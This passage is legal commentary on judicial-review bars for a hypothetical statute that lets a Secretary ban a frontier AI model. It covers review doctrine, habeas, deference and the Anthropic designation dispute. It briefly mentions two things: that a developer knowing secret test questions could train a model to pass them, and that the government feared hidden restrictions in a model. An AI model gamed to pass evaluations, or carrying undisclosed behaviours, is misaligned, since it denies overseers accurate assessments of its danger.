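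That would have been a sensible compromise and would not have required the Ninth Circuit to overrule anyone. The arguments against it are that the defendants allegedly knew about the listing and could have stopped giving, and that letting every donor reopen the question would leave juries deciding which foreign groups are terrorists. When Rahmani took the case to the Supreme Court, Clement, Keisler and Letter (2006), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, stressed for the government that the listing had been in effect the whole time. The Court declined to hear the case.

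### When the statute does not mention trials

Most review clauses specify where and when to challenge an agency's decision but not whether a defendant can challenge it later. The Supreme Court set a default rule for those clauses in a case about junk faxes. McLaughlin Chiropractic, a medical practice, had sued the healthcare company McKesson for faxing it advertisements. While the case was pending, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through online services, which eliminated most of the claim. The lower courts thought they had to follow that ruling because Congress had given the appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" over the commission's orders and set a 60-day deadline for challenges.

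In the Supreme Court's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for six justices that a court enforcing a law must decide for itself whether the agency has read it correctly, unless Congress has clearly forbidden this. He noted that Congress did so in the Clean Water Act, which expressly stops defendants in civil and criminal enforcement cases from challenging certain agency actions. He read *Yakus v. United States* (1944) as depending on similar wording and on wartime conditions. In a footnote he added that even a clear bar might violate due process, especially against companies that did not exist when the agency acted.

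Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two others, described the result as "ship first, litigate later". She imagined a company that flies plutonium across the country in breach of a nuclear safety rule, and challenges the rule only if the government catches it. Her worry applies at least as strongly to a dangerous AI model, which could do its damage long before a trial. Kavanaugh answered that few companies would risk ruinous liability when they could sue in advance. That is a good answer for the statutes he was discussing, which all allow an early lawsuit, but Developer D's law does not allow one.

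### Developer D as a defendant

D's clause provides that "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" the Secretary's finding. Prosecutors would argue that this is closer to the price-control law than to the drug law because it applies to every court, including trial courts. This is a respectable argument, and their best one from the text. They could also argue that the clause displaces the APA provision Kavanaugh relied on, which allows review in civil and criminal enforcement cases unless the law gave the defendant an earlier, adequate opportunity for review.

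But the price-control law took the defence away only after giving sellers another court to go to. If D's clause also covered trials, no court could ever check the finding. Neither *Yakus* nor *Afshari* supports that, and in *Afshari* Kleinfeld noted that he was not addressing a statute without judicial review. The clause does not mention prosecutions, and under *McLaughlin* an ambiguous clause is not enough to remove the defence, so a trial judge would very probably let D raise it.

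This route could get a judge to look at the evidence against D, which a lawsuit over procedure could not. In *McLaughlin* the Court noted that review in an enforcement case may cover whether an agency's order was arbitrary as well as whether the agency misread the law. D could therefore argue that the Secretary's tests had used the wrong version of the model. D might also see more of the file, because in a criminal case the judge can dismiss the charge if the government refuses to disclose classified evidence that the defence needs and a summary would not be enough.

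The judge would still not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. *Estep v. United States* (1946), which Marshall cited, is a useful guide. Congress had made draft boards' decisions "final", but the Supreme Court let a man who refused induction argue at his trial that his board had exceeded its powers. He could win only if the board's classification had no basis in fact. If courts applied that standard to D, a single credible test result might be enough to convict it. Sincerely believing that the Secretary was wrong would not be a defence.

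A victory would also be limited. The court would dismiss the charge, and prosecutors would struggle to bring another against D over the same designation, but the designation would remain in force for everyone else.

### The price of being heard

To get this hearing, D would have to deploy the model and wait for an indictment. Under the general federal sentencing law, a court can fine a company convicted of a felony up to $500,000, or twice what it gained from the crime if that is more. The executives who approved the deployment could go to prison, and habeas would give them only late and narrow review. D would also need a cloud provider and paying customers willing to share the risk. And prosecutors might not charge D at all, in which case the threat of prosecution would still scare off customers, but D would have no criminal case in which to contest the designation.

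Courts do not consider it unfair in itself that someone must risk a violation to challenge a law. Stone observed in *Yakus* that people can test most criminal laws only in this way. But courts do object when the penalties are so heavy that nobody would dare. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had cut railway fares and threatened railway staff with up to five years in prison for overcharging. The Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to deter a company from going to court are unconstitutional, because they have the same effect as a law barring it from court.

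*Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920) is even closer to D's position. A state commission had found that a laundry was a monopoly and fixed its prices. To get a court to review the order, the laundry had to disobey it, be fined for contempt by the commission, and appeal. Each day of disobedience could bring another fine. The Supreme Court let the laundry sue first. It added that if the laundry lost but had reasonable grounds for its challenge, the state could not collect the penalties that built up during the lawsuit.

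Modern courts have applied the principle more cautiously. General Electric challenged a federal law under which the Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up pollution. The company cannot sue to contest the order, so it must either comply and ask for its money back, or refuse and defend itself when the agency sues, risking fines of up to $37,500 a day. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit upheld this system, largely because a judge would examine the order before imposing any fine and could not fine a company that had good reason to refuse. General Electric also complained that an order by itself hurts a company's share price and credit. The court replied that harm from the market's reaction does not trigger due process protections.

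Two years later, in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple sue over an order to restore wetlands on their building plot without first defying it. The government said they might owe up to $75,000 for each day they waited. *Sackett* helps D less than it seems to, because the statute had no express bar on judicial review and the couple could rely on the APA.

The law D faces is harsher than the one General Electric challenged because it allows prison sentences and does not excuse a company that had good reason to think the designation was wrong. D could therefore sue the Secretary without deploying anything, arguing that the bar on review and the penalties together violate due process. Because that is a constitutional claim, the bar probably would not block it.

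The government would reply that D can safely decline to sell the model. The Court gave the wholesalers a similar answer in *Yakus*, but it also stressed that they could test the regulation without incurring any penalty, and D cannot. A judge persuaded by *Love* would most likely let D contest the designation first, but D should not expect permission to run the model in the meantime. In *Yakus*, the Court let Congress make sellers bear the losses from delay when the alternative was wartime inflation, and a judge who is told that a model might help attackers would probably do the same.

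D might also get a ruling without breaking the ban if one of its customers sued it for cutting off service. D would cite the designation as its defence, and the customer could reply that the designation was invalid. Kagan noted that *McLaughlin* lets parties to private lawsuits make this argument. No court has allowed it under a clause like D's, and the government might intervene to argue that the clause forbids it. The customer would need a real grievance, because federal courts do not decide staged disputes. If the government did not intervene and the customer won, the judgment would not bind the Secretary, and D could still face prosecution for switching the model back on.

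## Four ways to write a review bar for AI, tested

There are at least four ways Congress could try to bar courts from reviewing a designation, and Developer D's clause, "no court shall have jurisdiction to review", is one of them. Congress has not enacted any of the four for frontier models, so the results in the table are predictions, and some are much more certain than others.

| Draft | What Congress writes | Claims of unfair procedure or retaliation | Claim that the tests were wrong | Someone in custody |
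|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bar | No court may hear any claim about a designation, "including any constitutional claim" | Unsettled, though a trial judge would probably hear the procedural claim | No lawsuit | Can seek habeas |
| Silent bar | "No court shall have jurisdiction to review" a designation | Procedure very likely, retaliation probably | No lawsuit, but probably a defence at trial | Can seek habeas |
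| One-court clause | All challenges go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, on the agency's record, and only the judges see secret evidence | Yes | Yes, with deference to the Secretary | Can seek habeas, which the petition could not replace |
| Enforcement-first clause | No challenge until the government prosecutes or sues | At trial, or earlier if the penalties are severe | At trial, with deference | Can raise the defence at trial, or seek habeas if held without charge |

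### The total bar

A judge could not read the total bar narrowly, the way courts read the CIA Director's discretion in *Webster* and the President's "actions" in *Ralls*, and would have to decide whether the bar is valid, which a court always has power to do. D's best authorities are remarks in *Webster* and *Bartlett* that neither court needed for its result. The government would rely on Justice Scalia's dissent in *Webster* and on two later decisions, *Armstrong* and *Patchak*, which concerned statutory rights. On these authorities, D has somewhat better than an even chance of a hearing on its claim that it had no notice.

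D's retaliation claim looks a little weaker than its claim of unfair procedure. If no official has to listen to D and no judge may order one to, the bar is part of the unfair procedure. Punishing D for its speech is a wrong separate from the bar, so a court could more easily conclude that Congress had merely left it without a remedy, as some courts have concluded about claims for damages.

D would gain less from winning than it seems. After *Boumediene*, the appeals courts treated only the habeas paragraph of section 7 as invalid and enforced the rest. A court that found the total bar invalid would probably do something similar and hear only constitutional claims. D could then challenge unfair procedure but not bad evidence, as under the silent bar. Congress would also risk a judge deciding that the bar could not be divided, which would bring back ordinary APA review, much as the whole habeas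 statute came back into force at Guantanamo.

A criminal conviction based on a designation that no court could ever examine would almost certainly not survive. A "claim" is ordinarily something a plaintiff brings, so a defendant could argue that the bar does not cover defences. Even if it did, *Yakus* let Congress remove a defence only because sellers could go to another court, and *Mendoza-Lopez* required some meaningful review of an official finding that plays a critical part in a conviction. If Congress wanted the total bar to work, it would do better to drop the criminal penalty and enforce the ban another way, for example by refusing federal contracts to any company that sold the model.

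A jailed engineer could still seek habeas. Congress had barred courts from reviewing immigrants' deportation orders, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001) that immigrants could still seek habeas because Congress had not specifically mentioned it. The safest prediction about any of the four drafts is that, if Congress added habeas to the total bar, the addition would fail under *Boumediene* unless Congress validly suspended the writ or supplied an adequate substitute.

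### The silent bar

Judges would probably never strike down the silent bar, because they would not need to. *Ralls* binds the trial judges in Washington, and under its clear-statement rule they would still hear D's complaint that it had no notice and no chance to reply. The closest real example of a silent bar is in Section 3252.

None of D's ways around the silent bar would get a court to review the test results directly. A procedural claim would win D only the exchange of letters that Ralls won. A retaliation claim might lead the judge to examine the evidence of danger, as Scalia complained in *Webster*. So a hostile email from the Secretary would bring a company closer to a ruling on that evidence than an excellent report from its engineers would.

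If Congress mainly wants to protect the Secretary's judgement about danger, the silent bar would work almost as well as the total bar. It leaves open only the claims that Congress may not be able to exclude anyway. An engineer in custody would also be in a simpler position, because a clause that mentions neither habeas nor the Constitution raises no question about whether Congress could have excluded habeas or constitutional claims.

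### The one-court clause

Congress put a clause like the one-court clause in its 1996 law on terrorist organisations. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit said its grounds for overturning a listing under that law included an arbitrary decision, a violation of the Constitution or the statute, a failure to follow required procedures, and a lack of "substantial support" in the public file or the classified material. A company in D's position could raise all its complaints under such a clause. Courts have applied the 1996 law for decades, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Elgin* lets Congress send constitutional claims to a single court, so this draft would very probably be constitutional.

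The doubts are about two details. D must be able to put its own evidence into the file before it closes, because the judges will look at nothing else. A 60-day deadline doesn't speed up the ruling, so D would need the court to suspend the ban until it rules.

The court may not have the power to grant a suspension. When Anthropic asked for one in the spring of 2026, the government suggested that section 1327, the model for this draft, gives the judges no such power. The D.C. Circuit refused the request on other grounds and did not decide the question.

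The court's reasons would matter to D. A company seeking a suspension must show that it will probably win and that it will suffer harm no later ruling can repair, and the judges also weigh the government's and the public's interests. The court did not consider whether Anthropic would probably win. It accepted that some of the harm was irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government. But it treated the constitutional claims as mostly about money, reasoning that an earlier hearing would have helped Anthropic only by letting it keep profitable contracts. It also pointed to evidence that the dispute had won Anthropic customers.

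D has lost the right to sell its model to anyone, which is a much larger harm, and it is not asking the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. But the Secretary would argue that a suspension puts a dangerous model back on the market, and a judge who cannot yet tell who is right will be reluctant to take that risk.

The one-court clause closely resembles the D.C. Circuit review that failed in *Boumediene*, but D, unlike the detainees, is not in custody. The clause can therefore be valid for D and still be too weak to replace habeas for one of its engineers who is detained. If only D could file the petition, the engineer would have no part in the case, and so would have an even better argument than the Guantanamo detainees had.

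### The enforcement-first clause

Courts would probably uphold a clause that made D wait to challenge the finding until the government prosecuted it or sued for a fine. D could then raise all its objections at trial. In *Touby* the Supreme Court read a bar on reviewing drug listings as only postponing review, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted a similar wait for companies that receive pollution clean-up orders.

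The prison sentence is the weak point, because a judge following *Ex parte Young* and *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* might let D sue early if the penalty would deter anyone from deploying the model. Congress could answer most of this objection by replacing prison with a moderate fine and excusing a company that had reasonable grounds for its challenge.

A drafter should not copy the rest of the 1996 terrorism law into this clause. That law stops a defendant from disputing the listing at trial, which the Ninth Circuit accepted because the listed group could go to court beforehand. If Congress postponed every challenge until trial and then barred it at trial, the effect would be the same as the total bar. The 1996 provision also shows signs of haste, since the D.C. Circuit noticed in 1999 that it seemed to cite the wrong paragraph of its own statute.

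An engineer arrested for running the model would normally raise these arguments at trial, but someone held without charge could seek habeas at once.

### What judges check when they can review

A judge who is free to hear D's case may still decline to examine the Secretary's main conclusion. To support this, government lawyers most often cite the Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan's civilian labouring job with the Navy required a security clearance. The Navy refused him one and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears dismissal cases from federal employees, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could examine why the Navy had refused the clearance.

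The Court held, five to three, that the Board could not review the merits of the Navy's clearance decision. A clearance is a prediction about what someone might do, and the majority thought no outside body without expertise could determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error in assessing the potential risk". The Navy and the Board also used incompatible standards. The Navy granted a clearance only if that was clearly consistent with national security, so any doubt counted against the employee. The Board asked whether the agency's case was more likely right than wrong.

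That reasoning applies well to frontier models. Suppose tests suggest a one-in-five chance that D's model would let a novice shut down a hospital network. A judge asking whether the danger was more likely than not would lift the ban, while a Secretary whose job is to prevent unacceptable dangers would keep it. Congress is entitled to prefer the Secretary's standard, because better evidence can't settle how much risk the public should bear.

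But *Egan* concerned access to the government's own secrets, and the majority stressed that nobody has a right to a clearance. D had a legal right to sell its model until the Secretary removed it. The majority wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in this field "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress can ask them for closer review. Egan received the Navy's reasons, saw the evidence and replied before he lost his job, which is more than D's law provides.

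Justice Byron White, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had written a separate procedure, with a hearing, for dismissing security risks. He thought the ruling left employees unable to contest even false allegations. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, notes that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, although officials often cite it for broad or even unchecked presidential power. Neither the dissent nor the commentary has done much to limit the ruling in practice. In 2018 President Trump announced that he had revoked the security clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who had criticised him, and commentators thought courts could do very little about such a decision.

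The 1999 terrorism ruling is closer to D's situation because it concerned a public designation under a statute that expressly allowed judicial review. The People's Mojahedin and Sri Lanka's Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam had challenged their listings. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the D.C. Circuit could review the Secretary of State's findings that the groups were foreign and engaged in terrorism, but not the third required finding, that they threatened US nationals or national security. He relied on a 1948 case about airline routes, in which the Supreme Court had held that judges lack the aptitude and facilities for foreign policy decisions. He wrote that the court was "forbidden from saying" whether the Secretary's view of the threat was "completely irrational" or exactly right.

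Randolph gave the other findings only a light review too, asking whether the Secretary had enough information, on its face, to reach them. The file consisted entirely of hearsay, such as news reports and an intelligence paper, and nobody had tested any of it. He declined to present it as the facts of the case, and said the court was not lending its reputation to the Secretary's decision because it took no view on whether the material was true. People who read in a headline that a court had upheld the listings would probably miss this distinction.

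The ruling means that the findings a law requires may matter as much as its review clause. The Secretary must make only one finding about D's model, that it is "an unacceptable danger". A court following the 1999 ruling could treat that as a judgement about national security and refuse to examine it, even if Congress had repealed the review bar. Suppose the law instead required the Secretary to find that the model had completed a named task in a documented test, that its safeguards had failed to stop it, and that the resulting danger was unacceptable. A judge could then review the first two findings and leave the third to the Secretary.

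Courts have been least willing to review military action. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Its owners sued for compensation and over official statements that tied them to Osama bin Laden. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some disputes to Congress and the President. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* summarises the holding as barring the foreign target of a strike from challenging the strike's wisdom in court. The owners argued that the government had its facts wrong about the plant, much like what D argues about its model.

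*El-Shifa* should still not block D's challenge. D is an American company contesting a peacetime decision under a statute, and the majority distinguished between the wisdom of an attack and the legal authority for it. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, objected that the Supreme Court had never used the doctrine to avoid deciding whether the executive had broken a statute. The case would help the government more if the Secretary had designated a foreign model and the military had then disabled the servers running it.

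In its most recent decision on deference in a technology case, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 TikTok law. The government had not shown that China had used the app to spy on Americans. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland*, the justices accepted that China might use users' data to track federal employees, build files for blackmail and spy on companies, and gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky criticised that deference in the ABA Journal.

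TikTok's lawyers were challenging Congress's own judgement, made in a law that named the company, whereas D's lawyers would be challenging one official's finding, which courts have less reason to assume reflects wide agreement. The justices also stressed that their ruling was narrow and depended heavily on TikTok's size and Chinese ownership. Even so, a government lawyer defending D's designation would cite the case prominently, because the Court accepted a forecast of harm as a sufficient reason to close a very large business.

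A similar standard decided Anthropic's case in Washington. As Huamani reports, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude. It is much harder to prove that a fear is unreasonable than that it is mistaken.

### Evidence about a model

AI evidence makes all of this more difficult. Suppose the government's testers ask D's model to break into a copy of a hospital network, and it succeeds in one attempt out of twenty. D can truthfully report that the model fails 95 per cent of the time. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that twenty all fail is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, so an attacker who tries twenty times would get in about 64 per cent of the time. If the model fails for the same reason on every attempt, the attacker's chance of success could be far lower.

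The two sides could also disagree about whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, whether they had given it tools that customers do not have, and whether a novice with an ordinary search engine would have done as well. A judge applying the usual standard does not have to resolve these scientific disagreements. In DJI's case the D.C. Circuit noted that the threshold for enough evidence "is not high". Either the 5 per cent or the 64 per cent figure would probably be a reasonable basis for a decision, so the court would uphold the Secretary's choice.

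Some judges may not think the tests matter much. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May 2026 hearing in Anthropic's case, Katsas said the model "is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". A company can hardly prove that its model has no hidden restrictions. And if unpredictability is itself evidence of danger, the government could designate any frontier model on the market.

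Which court Congress sends a case to affects how well technical questions can be examined. In April the D.C. Circuit had to ask both sides to brief whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. The trial judge in California had sworn statements on the same question, and could also have heard engineers under cross-examination or appointed an independent expert. This is a strong argument against starting disputes about AI systems in the D.C. Circuit.

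Secrecy causes a different problem here than in terrorism cases. Besides keeping attack methods secret, the government may want to hide its test questions because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That is a good reason for secrecy, but a judge reading the test report alone has nobody to point out its flaws. Access for a technical expert with a security clearance would probably help D more than the access DJI's lawyers may get to the Pentagon's secret file, because lawyers would not spot a badly designed test either.

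The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's petition but still didn't rule until 206 days after the designation. A developer that replaces its best model twice a year would have retired the designated model before the first judgment.

A court must dismiss a case as moot when no ruling could make any practical difference. Several months after the D.C. Circuit heard DJI's appeal, the Pentagon published a new list that named the company again for partly new reasons. The court decided that the case over the old listing was not moot, because each listing might separately damage DJI's reputation and the Pentagon might repeat the same mistakes. But it left open whether the case might become moot later.

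D's claim would affect whether it could continue its case after withdrawing the model. If D complains that the Secretary gave no notice, a ruling would still be useful, because the Secretary will probably do the same thing to D's next model. If D complains that the testers misread one result, withdrawing the model may end the dispute, and the Secretary can designate the replacement on a different test. Over a few years, a company could win several procedural rulings without any court deciding whether one of its models was dangerous.

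### How much to leave to the Secretary

The strongest reason to limit review is the need for speed, but that only supports letting the Secretary act before a court reviews the finding. Courts can also move quickly when they have to. The Supreme Court heard TikTok's case on 10 January 2025 and decided it a week later, just before the law took effect.

Defenders of deference also appeal to accountability. Thayer, who supported the government against Anthropic, wrote that a supplier cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials who answer to the voters should set the terms of war. This argument is persuasive when the Pentagon is deciding what to buy, but much weaker when an official forbids a company to sell to hospitals and schools, because the company is not claiming a say in any military decision.

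The argument that courts should defer to expertise is harder to answer, because the government may know more than any judge about biological weapons or foreign hackers. Judges would be foolish to choose between rival estimates of how many novices a model might help cause harm. But expertise protects the public only if the experts made the decision, and in Anthropic's case the contract negotiator wrote the risk assessment. Judge Lin called the Pentagon's reason a pretext, while the D.C. Circuit accepted it. Whichever court was right, neither could have examined the Pentagon's reason under a total bar.

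Honest mistakes are probably more common than bad faith. An agency that has publicly announced a danger has little incentive to look for its own errors, while the company's engineers have every incentive to find them. Judicial review can use that incentive by forcing the agency to read the engineers' reply. This puts little burden on the judge, who does not need to understand the model to see that the Secretary has ignored a serious objection.

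### *Boumediene*'s test as a design standard

*Boumediene*'s test for an adequate substitute is still a useful way to judge a review clause. In outline, it requires that a judge be able to rule on the executive's legal authority, correct its mistakes, consider new evidence and order release. The Court wrote the test for prisoners, so it does not bind Congress here, and no court would strike down the one-court clause because D could not meet it.

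The one-court clause meets the part about legal authority but only partly meets the part about mistakes, because the judges would defer to the Secretary and might read the most important evidence without hearing D's answer to it. Congress could improve the clause by requiring separate factual findings and letting an expert with a security clearance examine the tests on D's behalf. For a company, the equivalent of release is an order lifting the ban. For that order to be useful, the law should state that the court may also suspend the ban while the case continues, which would settle the question the D.C. Circuit left open in April.

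The one-court clause is weakest at handling new evidence, which AI developers need to submit more than most. Within weeks of a designation, D might add a safeguard that blocks the dangerous behaviour, or an outside laboratory might repeat the government's test and get a different result. The agency's file would include neither development, just as Mohamed Nechla's file lacked his employer's testimony. Congress could let D ask for a new test at any time, require an answer within a fixed number of days, and allow a judge to review a refusal, which the Pentagon's rules for detainees did not.
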